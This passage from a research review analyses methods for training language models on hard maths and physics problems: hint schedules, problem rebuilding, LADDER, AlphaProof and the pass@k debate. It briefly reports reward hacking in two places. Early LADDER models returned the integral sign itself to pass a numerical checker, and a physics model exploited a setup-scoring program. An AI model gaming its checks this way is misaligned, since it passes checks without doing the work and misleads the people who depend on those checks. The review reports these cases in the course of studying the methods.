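A bigger change is to show the model part of a solution, as in the guided versions described earlier. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, had a stronger model write those solutions and trained the weaker one only on problems it had never solved. Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 rollouts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote step-by-step solutions to these and reached the known answer on 136 problems. Zhu and Han kept the 128 with the shortest text. They checked only the final answer, so a solution with faulty steps could still pass.

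After 1,200 training steps of plain GRPO on all 2,000 problems, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of the 147 hard problems. Before any training, hints raised its pass@8 on these problems from 2.2% to 34.0% when they gave a quarter of the solution, and to 85.4% when they gave all of it.

Zhu and Han reduce the hints as the model succeeds. Each problem has a limit, g, on how many solution steps can be revealed, which starts at the full length of the solution. Each time the problem comes up, a random number of steps between 0 and g is revealed. If about half or more of the eight rollouts succeed, g drops to the number of steps revealed. Otherwise g stays the same, so it never rises.

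The chance that the model gets the problem without a hint is 1/(g + 1). For a nine-step solution, this chance starts at 10%. It rises to 20% if the model succeeds when shown four steps, and when g reaches 0 the model always works without hints. AdaBack, an earlier method that also adjusts hints for each problem, shows more of the solution again after a failure. By the end of training, the model worked without hints on about 40% of visits to problems under AdaBack and about 60% under the new rule.

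The next table gives percentage accuracy on problems outside the training set. The 22 hard problems are the ones of the 200 ordinary problems that the base model failed in all 64 rollouts.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | 22 hard problems | 200 ordinary problems | AIME 2024 to 2026 | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 47.5 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Imitating the 128 solutions | 13.6 | 54.5 | 24.2 | 39.8 |
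| Plain GRPO on 2,000 problems | 23.9 | 68.6 | 24.8 | 44.3 |
| AdaBack on 128 hard problems | 29.5 | 67.2 | 28.5 | 45.8 |
| New rule on 128 hard problems | 31.8 | 68.2 | 29.5 | 47.3 |

The new rule's lead over plain GRPO on the 22 hard problems is less than two problems. The evidence from AIME is stronger. With 256 attempts at each of 90 questions, the base model solved about 52, the model trained with plain GRPO 54, and the one trained with the new rule 63. For a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, the results fell in the same order on the nine-test average.

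Zhu and Han describe this as a roughly sixteenfold gain in data efficiency, since 128 problems did at least as well as 2,000. Using fewer problems did not save compute, because every run had the same number of training steps. Each of the 128 problems came up about 1,200 times, compared with about 77 for each of the 2,000. Finding the 128 also took 64 rollouts on every problem in the full set. The plain GRPO run had no access to DeepSeek's solutions, which is another difference between the runs.

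Imitating the stronger model's solutions raised the average by only three points, so copying them does not account for the result, though the imitation run was very short. Plain GRPO on the 128 hard problems alone would have been a more useful control. The model would have had some successes to learn from, because a pass@8 of 2.2% means that about three of the 128 groups contain one at the start. Without this control, the benefit of the hints can't be separated from the benefit of concentrating on hard problems.

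### Taking a problem apart and building new ones

In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) changed the problems much more. They used stronger models to split each hard problem into simpler sub-problems and then build new problems from similar pieces. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI far larger than most of the models in these experiments.

Before training, Lu and colleagues tested whether seeing a solved sub-problem helps a model solve the original problem. They took 98 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight rollouts, none of which was cut off for length. For each problem, a stronger model wrote a simpler sub-problem that used some of the same reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b received the sub-problem and its solution as a worked example. Another model checked that the example did not give away the solution to the original. Average accuracy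 on the hard problems rose from 0% to 46.9%, and gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 at least once.

The worked example was only in the prompt and did not change the model's parameters, so without it the model would be no better at the problem than before. Luck on a second test can explain very little of the rise, since the untrained model got only 1.7% of fresh attempts right in a later test on about 1,250 similar problems. But the check had no control with an unrelated worked example. The sub-problem's author also knew the full solution, so their choice of example may have supplied the missing idea.

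The training data came from a longer process:

1. A stronger model solves the hard problem. Its solution counts only if the final answer matches the known one.
2. It writes up to three easier sub-problems with solutions. The software shows them to a set of student models and keeps them if at least one student then does better on the hard problem. It splits the sub-problems again in the same way, up to three levels deep.
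3. The stronger model writes harder variants of the smallest pieces and combines them into new problems, following the way the original pieces fitted together.
4. gpt-oss-120b tries each new problem eight times. The problem enters the training set if between one and seven attempts succeed, with at least one complete correct answer inside the token limit.

The model therefore trains on the rebuilt problems, not on the sub-problems from the second step. These new problems don't come with answers, so the stronger models have to supply and verify them. Lu and colleagues had three other models check 150 of the answers. The three unanimously rejected 8%, and at least two accepted 80%.

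The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks after training with answers of up to about 16,000 tokens. The middle rows are controls. One used existing problems that gpt-oss-120b solved only some of the time, and the other used variations that the same stronger models wrote directly from the hard problems.

| Training of gpt-oss-120b | Test limit of 16,000 tokens | Test limit of 32,000 tokens |
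|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 75.9% |
| Existing problems of suitable difficulty | 67.1% | 72.0% |
| Direct variations | 66.4% | 75.6% |
| Rebuilt problems | 69.6% | 77.4% |

With the shorter limit, the rebuilt problems added 8.3 percentage points, but selecting suitable existing problems had already added 5.8. With the longer limit, the gain shrank to 1.5 points. Much of what the model learned was probably how to finish within 16,000 tokens, since the untrained model with twice that limit did better than any of the trained models at the shorter one. The gain held up better on a harder set of 47 competition problems, where accuracy at the longer limit rose from 16.2% to 27.1%, or about five more problems solved.

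The same stronger models wrote both the direct variations and the rebuilt problems, so comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the models' knowledge from that of the construction method. In a separate comparison on four benchmarks, using similar numbers of problems from the same source, training on the original problems gave 65.3%, direct variations 63.9% and rebuilt problems 69.2%. In that run, asking a stronger model for more problems was not enough, and the improvement came from taking the problems apart and rebuilding them.

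Rebuilding also used more of the stronger models' time. In a test on 64 hard problems, Lu and colleagues gave the direct method a slightly larger budget than rebuilding and counted how many led to a new problem that was suitably difficult, really different and based on the same reasoning. The direct method produced such a problem for 13 of the 64, and rebuilding did for 28. The researchers did not train a model on the results. No run had gpt-oss-120b write its own problems, so the experiments show that a good method gets more out of the stronger models, but not how well it would work without them.

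Training on rebuilt problems helped the model solve the original ones. Lu and colleagues retested gpt-oss-120b on about 1,250 problems that it had failed in all eight rollouts. Without training, it solved 9.5% of them at least once in eight attempts. After training on direct variations it solved 23.2%, and after training on rebuilt problems it solved 25.0%. Both clearly improved on the untrained model, but on these hard problems, rebuilding was only slightly better than asking for variations.

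### When one problem is the goal

All these methods use hard problems to make a model better at mathematics, but sometimes the goal is to solve the hard problem itself. A mathematician who needs a proof of one theorem does not care whether the program that found it can prove others. In such cases, success on the training problem is what counts, so a held-out test is unnecessary. It still matters whether the solution is correct, and whether the same compute would have found it without the training.

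In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) worked on indefinite integrals, which are often hard to find but easy to check. A model wrote simpler variants of a difficult integral, then simpler variants of those, up to three levels down. Just asking for easier versions produced many near-copies, so the researchers had the model list possible changes, such as lowering an exponent, and gave it three to five of those changes, chosen at random, with each request.

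A variant needs no stored answer. If the model proposes F as the integral of f, the software picks five random points x between −10 and 10 and checks at each one whether

F(x + 0.05) − F(x − 0.05) ≈ ∫ f(t) dt, taken from x − 0.05 to x + 0.05

The checker calculates the right-hand side numerically and accepts a difference of up to 1%. In early versions, the model could return the integral sign itself as its answer, and the checker would evaluate it correctly. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers.

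The software checked the solutions but not whether a variant was easier. In one published example, the original problem is to integrate (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), and the first simplification is x²/(x⁴ + 1). The original reduces to 1/(x² + 1), which has a textbook integral, while the supposedly easier variant takes much more work. In one experiment, about 8% of the variants were too hard for a computer algebra program to solve in five seconds. Such mistakes waste compute but do little other harm.

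The first experiment tested general ability by training Llama-3.2-3B on about 5,000 variants of 10 integrals. The model's accuracy on 100 other integrals rose from 1% to 82%, and only five of the variants matched a test question. As a control, Simonds and Yoshiyama trained the same model on the 10 original integrals alone. Its accuracy never exceeded 3% and fell to 0% within 30 steps. This shows that the variants made learning possible, but the control had only 10 problems to practise on instead of thousands. A collection of ordinary textbook integrals might have worked as well, but no run tested that.

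A seven-billion-parameter model also improved on new problems after training on 9,000 variants of old questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a university integration contest. Its score on the 20 questions of the 2025 qualifying exam rose from 50% to 73%.

In the last step, the model wrote about 800 variants of each question it still got wrong and trained on them for 100 steps. The software then restored the earlier model before moving on to the next question. This solved three or four more questions and raised the score to 90%. A question counted as solved if the model produced a correct answer at any point in those 100 steps, so the 90% is not comparable with ordinary accuracy on one attempt. The fairer comparison is with 100 attempts by the model before this extra training, and Simonds and Yoshiyama report that training on variants did better.

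The same procedure solved none of those questions when applied to the model that had not trained on the old contest questions. A few hundred variants of one problem could build on a model's general skill but could not make up for its absence.

### Training on variants of one theorem

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applied the idea to mathematical proofs on a much larger scale. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. A neural network suggests the next steps, and a search program explores the most promising ones. AlphaProof trains on about 80 million formal problems before it attempts a target theorem.

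If a long search fails to prove the target, Gemini, Google's language model, writes variants of it. The prompt includes examples from a set of 791 problems paired with variants. Some variants are simpler or more general than the target, while others are possible intermediate results or analogous statements. A separate program creates more variants by changing individual assumptions and goals. The most promising variants become starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

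Lean first checks that each variant is a well-formed statement. A well-formed variant may still be false, so AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove it, and the network learns from whichever attempt succeeds. The target problem is included alongside the variants. The method needs no reference answers, and a mistaken proof cannot earn a reward by luck.

The table shows the share of theorems AlphaProof proved in two collections of competition problems. One comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry problems, and the other from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. Compute is the average per problem, measured in time on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

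| Method and compute per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants solved many theorems that 12 hours of search had not, but it used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. No search was run with that much compute, so the advantage of training on variants can only be estimated. Extending search from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. If search kept improving at the same rate for each tenfold increase, another factor of 1,000 would add about 12 and 13 points, compared with the 15 and 17 that training on variants added. Search usually has diminishing returns, so the true advantage is probably larger than this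 estimate.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems after training for two to three days on variants of each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on the other two, both in combinatorics. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Another system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

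These proofs are complete successes regardless of what the network learned while finding them. Hubert and colleagues measured general ability separately, by testing AlphaProof on unseen problems during its main training, before it worked on any particular target. The scores in the bottom two rows of the table are not evidence that a network trained on variants of one theorem would do better on the next theorem.

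### Later systems that train on the target alone

Several systems from 2026 also worked on a single target problem, but without easier variants of it. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) addresses problems where the reward is a score that can always improve, such as the speed of a program or the tightness of a mathematical bound. An imperfect solution earns a partial reward, and the model can build on that solution in its next attempt, so earlier solutions serve as the stepping stones.

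Their method, TTT-Discover, trains gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps with 512 rollouts each, at a cost of about $500 per problem. Since only the best solution matters, it does not maximise the average reward R. Its objective is

log of the average of e^(βR)

where a larger β puts more emphasis on the highest rewards. The method improved the best known upper bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a program for Nvidia's H100 chip that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. The control spent the same 25,600 rollouts on independent attempts by the untrained model, a comparison at equal sampling that AlphaProof's results lack.

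Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that the model only has to solve this one problem and need not generalise to others. Its average attempt can be poor, as long as one attempt sets a record. The method depends on graded scores because, like GRPO, it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. For a theorem that is either proved or not, easier variants are still one way to get training started.

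Two systems from October 2026 change which part of the program learns from the target. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, so the much larger model that writes the solutions doesn't have to be trained. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model to improve the tools and workflow used in the search, and rewards the model when the best solution so far gets better.

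## Whether the gains reach problems the model never trained on

A system that trains on variants of one theorem has succeeded once it proves that theorem. Most reinforcement learning aims to help with new problems too, but *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raised doubts about how much it does. The paper found that trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts.

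### The base-model dispute

Most of the mathematics tests used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The base models caught up with the trained ones when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

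Average accuracy alone could not have shown this. The next table uses invented numbers for 90 test questions. Within each group, every question has the same success rate.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass@32 before | Pass@32 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 30 | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Middle 30 | 15% | 45% | 99% | 100% |
| Hardest 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 90 | 25% | 45% | 66% | 67% |

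Average accuracy rises by 20 points, yet the model still solves none of the hardest third of the questions. This is an extreme case of the Matthew Effect, in which the gains go to questions the model could already sometimes solve. Pass@32 barely changes because the model could already solve the other questions within 32 attempts.

Yue and colleagues chose pass@k because training that teaches new abilities should raise it even when k is large. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. In a later talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same result from a preliminary test on Magistral Medium, a stronger reasoning model from June 2025. Pass@k can detect improvement, since a model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every k.

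One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the GSM8K questions that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. Other researchers objected that the training runs were too short, and *ProRL* reported wider gains from longer training.

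*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) examined whether the reported crossovers were statistically sound. The estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same rollouts, so one curve can dip below another by chance and stay there. Yang's test therefore requires clear evidence that the trained model is ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Yang applied it to nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. One model passed narrowly, and none passed after a correction for the number of tests. The losses may still have been real. For one of these models, the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size.

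The token limit also changed the result. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the software cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers but 12.2% of those from DeepScaleR, its trained version. That made the base model look worse than it was, and the curves did not cross. At about 32,000 tokens, the software cut off few answers, and the curves clearly crossed on the same 1,000 problems. Yang then tested four models at the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that matched DeepScaleR's training set.

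| Trained model | Lead over base model, 1 attempt | Lead over base model, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

The losses are statistically clear for the two smaller models, while the larger models show no clear loss. In another experiment, Yang trained a small model with GRPO in four ways. All four versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

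These averages combine large gains on some problems with large losses on others. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The ProRL model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Across the models, the success rate fell to zero on about 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and these problems account for the whole loss at large k. On such a problem, the trained model usually repeated the same wrong answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes the loss to training that moves a model away from rare correct solutions.

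Most other rarely solved problems became easier, but pass@k at large k barely increases when that happens. If the success rate on a problem falls from 1% to 0.01%, pass@256 drops from 92% to 2.5%. If the success rate rises from 1% to 7%, pass@256 only goes from 92% to nearly 100%. A base model's lead at large k is therefore good evidence that the trained model lost some solutions, but weak evidence that it learned nothing from training.

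### Finishing, reliability and reach

*What Outcome RL Buys*, from October 2026, instead divides the ordinary pass@1 gain into three parts. Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the token limit. Reliability is the gain from completed answers being correct more often. Reach is the gain from problems that the base model could not solve.

Let f be the share of rollouts that finish and c the share of finished rollouts that are correct, with 0 for the base model and 1 for the trained one. Accuracy is f · c, and outside the problems set aside for reach, the gain splits into

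finishing = (f₁ − f₀) · c₁

reliability = f₀ · (c₁ − c₀)

Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for an accuracy of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for an accuracy of 54%. Finishing accounts for 18 points of the 24-point gain and reliability for the other six. The formula attributes to finishing the part of the gain that comes from both improving together, so it somewhat favours finishing.

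Reach measures the trained model's successes on problems the base model left unsolved, meaning the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Subtracting the base model's successes on problems the trained model left unsolved removes most of the effect of luck.

The study applied this split to 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained mainly on mathematics from base models that could already reason at length. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. On the problems that produced the finishing gains at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80% on the same problems, so their failures at the lower limit came mostly from running out of tokens.

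Sixteen of the models had trained with limits that let their base models finish at least 93% of their physics answers. For these models, the average physics gain was 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. The gain from reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four test sets, two in physics and two in mathematics. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, five remained convincing after more sampling or a closer reading of the answers.

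The strict definition of reach excludes problems that the base model never solved if even one of its attempts ran out of tokens. Counting those problems as unsolved would raise the reach of ProRL v2, which trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, from almost zero to 6.7 points. Language models that compared the solutions found that the base models had usually written the decisive step but failed to carry it through.

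QuestA and KnowRL, two methods that train with hints, had the highest reach on the harder physics set, at 1.8 and 1.5 points. This is some evidence that training with hints can help with new problems, though the effect is small. KnowRL used QuestA's training problems, so the choice of problems may explain the result better than the hints do.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

The same study then tested whether training can teach a model what it lacks, using physics problems and the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The model most often got the setup wrong, which involves choosing the physical principle and the relevant quantities before doing any algebra.

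Training mixed 160 hard problems with many easier ones. The base model solved at most 16 of the 160 when given eight attempts at each. The held-out set had 87 problems that the base model had solved at most once in eight attempts. Both standards are looser than requiring the model to fail every rollout, and the base model scored 16% on the held-out set when tested again. For problems with several parts, the reward was the share of answers that were correct.

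Plain reinforcement learning raised the held-out score from 16% to 26% because the model finished more of its answers. The share finished within about 12,000 tokens rose from 39% to 69%, while accuracy on finished answers stayed at 38%. The next table shows the results when training also supplied the setup, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| How training supplied the setup | Effect during training | Held-out score compared with plain training |
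|---|---|---|
| A hint in the prompt, phased out over time | The model stated 92% of the setup's claims, up from 55% | +1 point (−1 to +3) |
| A teacher's derivation | Treated problems rose from 12% to 59% solved | −5 points (−8 to −3) |
| A written setup section, graded by a judge | Correct sections rose from 29% to 45% | −3 points (−5 to −1) |
| Examples that open with questions about the setup | 99% of answers opened with questions | No better than the untrained model |
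| A reward for stating the setup | The model exploited the scoring program | Not measurable |

When every attempt in a group failed, the software replaced up to four of them with correct derivations from the teacher. The teacher had seen a hint, but the student trained on these answers as if it had written them without one. Success on the problems that received derivations rose from 12% to 59%. Ordinary training probably explains part of that gain, because success on problems that never received one also rose in the same run, though only from 17% to 31%.

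The benefit did not spread to the 371 training problems without derivations, where the model ended 5.1 points below plain training. It did no better on problems similar to the treated ones than on the rest. Its answers had also become about 15% longer, which is a disadvantage under a token limit. Unlike the weighting that Agrawal and colleagues use, the method did not correct for the hint, so a version that did might avoid the loss, even if it produced no transfer.

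The gains from the repeated practice described earlier, which used no outside solutions, did not extend to other problems either. The practice helped with the 60 problems the model returned to, but not with the other 293 hard training problems or the held-out set.

### Why finishing spreads and knowledge may not

*What Outcome RL Buys* explains the difference through the gradient. Write each reward as r = f · c, where f is 1 if the rollout finishes and c is 1 if its answer is correct. The update for a problem is proportional to the covariance between the reward and ∇log π, which splits into

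Cov(f · E[c | f], ∇log π) + E[f · Cov(c, ∇log π | f)]

The left-hand term reinforces whatever helps the model finish within the token limit. That limit is the same for every problem, so these updates point in similar directions and add up across the batch. The right-hand term reinforces whatever makes a finished answer correct. If each problem needs different knowledge, those updates have little in common and add up only when the model trains on the same problem again. Chen and colleagues found similarly unrelated gradients on unlearnable problems.

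The account fits the measurements but has not been tested directly. It also predicts that what a model learns on some problems will help with others when many of them need the same step. Problems do share a step in the star-graph puzzle and the RGPO simulation, and in both, training helped with new problems.

Learning might still have spread to problems the model already solved sometimes, because the repeated-practice run used problems it rarely solved. The study leaves this possibility open. Problems the model sometimes solves give the most reliable training signal. In this experiment, those it solved one to six times in eight attempts improved by 16 to 18 points by the time training returned to them, compared with about five points for problems it never solved and about two for those it nearly always solved.

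A follow-up test gives the exception some support. Each of the 160 hard training problems had a twin, an easier problem that used the same physics and method. Scores rose 9.6 points more on twins of problems that had earned rewards late in training than on the other twins. Between 26% and 62% of that difference came from finishing, depending on the run and how the calculation divides the gain. The rest was mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. There was no measurable difference on twins that both models could finish, but there were few of these.

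The experiment was small, with one run of at most 60 updates per method, and the model saw each problem about twice. Nearly all the hard training problems came from a different collection than the held-out ones, so the two sets were less likely to require the same knowledge. The test could detect an effect about a third as large as the gain from plain training, but it could have missed a smaller one. The result is a reason not to assume that higher solve rates on treated problems will carry over to held-out ones. It does not rule out such transfer in longer runs or in mathematics, where POPE found small gains on HMMT.

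### A curriculum in three rounds

Cai and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in June 2026. They sorted 1,948 training problems into five difficulty groups using the grading described earlier, averaged over three repetitions. In each of three rounds, they then measured the difficulty of every problem, trained the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher, and ran GRPO on a chosen range of difficulty. The teacher's solutions covered only the two hardest groups.

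The table shows how the training problems moved between groups for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Group | Attempts to first success | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 141 | 1,070 | 1,201 | 1,248 |
| Medium | 2–8 | 970 | 689 | 570 | 535 |
| Hard | 9–32 | 526 | 68 | 57 | 49 |
| Frontier | 33–256 | 198 | 80 | 77 | 71 |
| Beyond | More than 256 | 113 | 41 | 43 | 45 |

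The never-solved group shrank from 113 problems to 45, but the whole decrease came in the first round. For Qwen2.5-7B, it shrank from 61 to 51, again with no lasting progress after the early rounds. Only Qwen3-8B improved in every round, from 88 to 48. These are training problems, so the decreases could reflect learning specific to them.

The held-out tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The next table averages pass@256 over the three.

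| Model | Base model | Plain GRPO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

The average gain over the base models is 9.8 points, but each year's 30 AIME questions count as much in these averages as all 500 MATH500 questions. The results for individual problems are stronger evidence. In 538 cases across the five models, a base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these at least once. If this were only luck on a second test, about as many problems would have gone from solved to unsolved, but only 38 did. Like SOAR, the method therefore improved results on held-out problems that the base model had consistently failed.

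It is less clear that the models learned to reason about those problems. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model, yet its pass@1 on MATH-500 started at only 15.2%. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, reasoning models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters were right on at least 85% of the MATH-500 answers they finished. Many of the larger model's answers probably failed because they ran out of tokens or the checker could not parse them, though Cai and colleagues do not state a token limit. The teacher's solutions all ended with a boxed answer, so they may have taught the models to finish and format their work.

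The controls also leave the role of the curriculum uncertain. Plain GRPO had no teacher solutions, and no run used those solutions alone or with ordinary GRPO. The solutions themselves could explain some of the gain, since Yue and colleagues found that learning from another model's solutions raised pass@k, and Yang found that a model trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of its base even at 4,096 attempts. There were few solutions, at most 103 per model, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the difficulty ranges.

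The difficulty ranges did not follow a consistent order. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained only on the never-solved group in the first round and on problems of every difficulty in the last, the reverse of the usual order. Qwen3-8B, which gained the most over its base model, used the same range in all three rounds. It gained 14.2 of its 17 points with plain GRPO. The results support the claim that teacher solutions and repeated selection of problems, used together, led to more solved test problems than plain GRPO. This is narrower than the title's claim that "curriculum reinforcement learning" extends the base model's abilities.

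One of the reported pass@1 figures is also doubtful. The main results give Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of 63.9% on MATH500 after the curriculum, but the full results give 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two.

### Which problems will improve

Cai and colleagues chose teacher examples close to the limit of what the model could solve, and many other methods also select problems by success rate. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tested how well such measures predict improvement. Duan examined 18 trained versions of two base models with 1.5 billion parameters. Other groups had released most of the trained versions. The study focused on held-out competition problems that the base model had solved in 1 to 25 of 256 attempts, so any gain came from training on something else.

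Independent training runs largely agreed on which problems improved. Duan used this agreement to estimate how well a perfect predictor could do, since no predictor can account for random differences between runs. If a predictor has correlation ρ with the average gain, and that average has reliability R, the predictor explains a share ρ²/R of the predictable variation in gains.

The best measures available before training captured 30% for one base model and 24% for the other. They included the base model's success rate, the probability it gave to a correct solution, and a larger model's success rate. The larger model's success rate was the strongest single measure for both base models. The base model's own success rate captured only about 4% and 10%, respectively, by the same formula.

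The gains of another trained version of the same base model were a better predictor of which problems would improve than any measure from the base model itself. The gains of two such versions had a correlation of 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for the other, while the best measure from the base model reached 0.36 and 0.17. Between the two base models, the gains had a correlation of only 0.25. Which problems improve therefore depends on what a particular model already knows, which a general difficulty rating cannot show.

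Success rates still help in choosing stepping stones, because they show whether the model can learn from a problem at all. They show much less about whether that learning will help on other problems. In Sun and colleagues' work, two families of factory puzzles were about equally difficult, but only one led to success on the target puzzles. Duan's results do not directly rank stepping stones, because they concern the problems that benefit from training, not the ones used for training. They also exclude problems the base model never solved, which success rates cannot rank because the rate is zero for all of them.

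A more informative way to choose would be to train briefly on each candidate set and measure the change on separate hard problems. SOAR does this automatically, but it uses a lot of compute. If a trained version of the same base model already exists, testing it on the hard problems first takes much less compute and shows which ones have success rates that have already started to rise.
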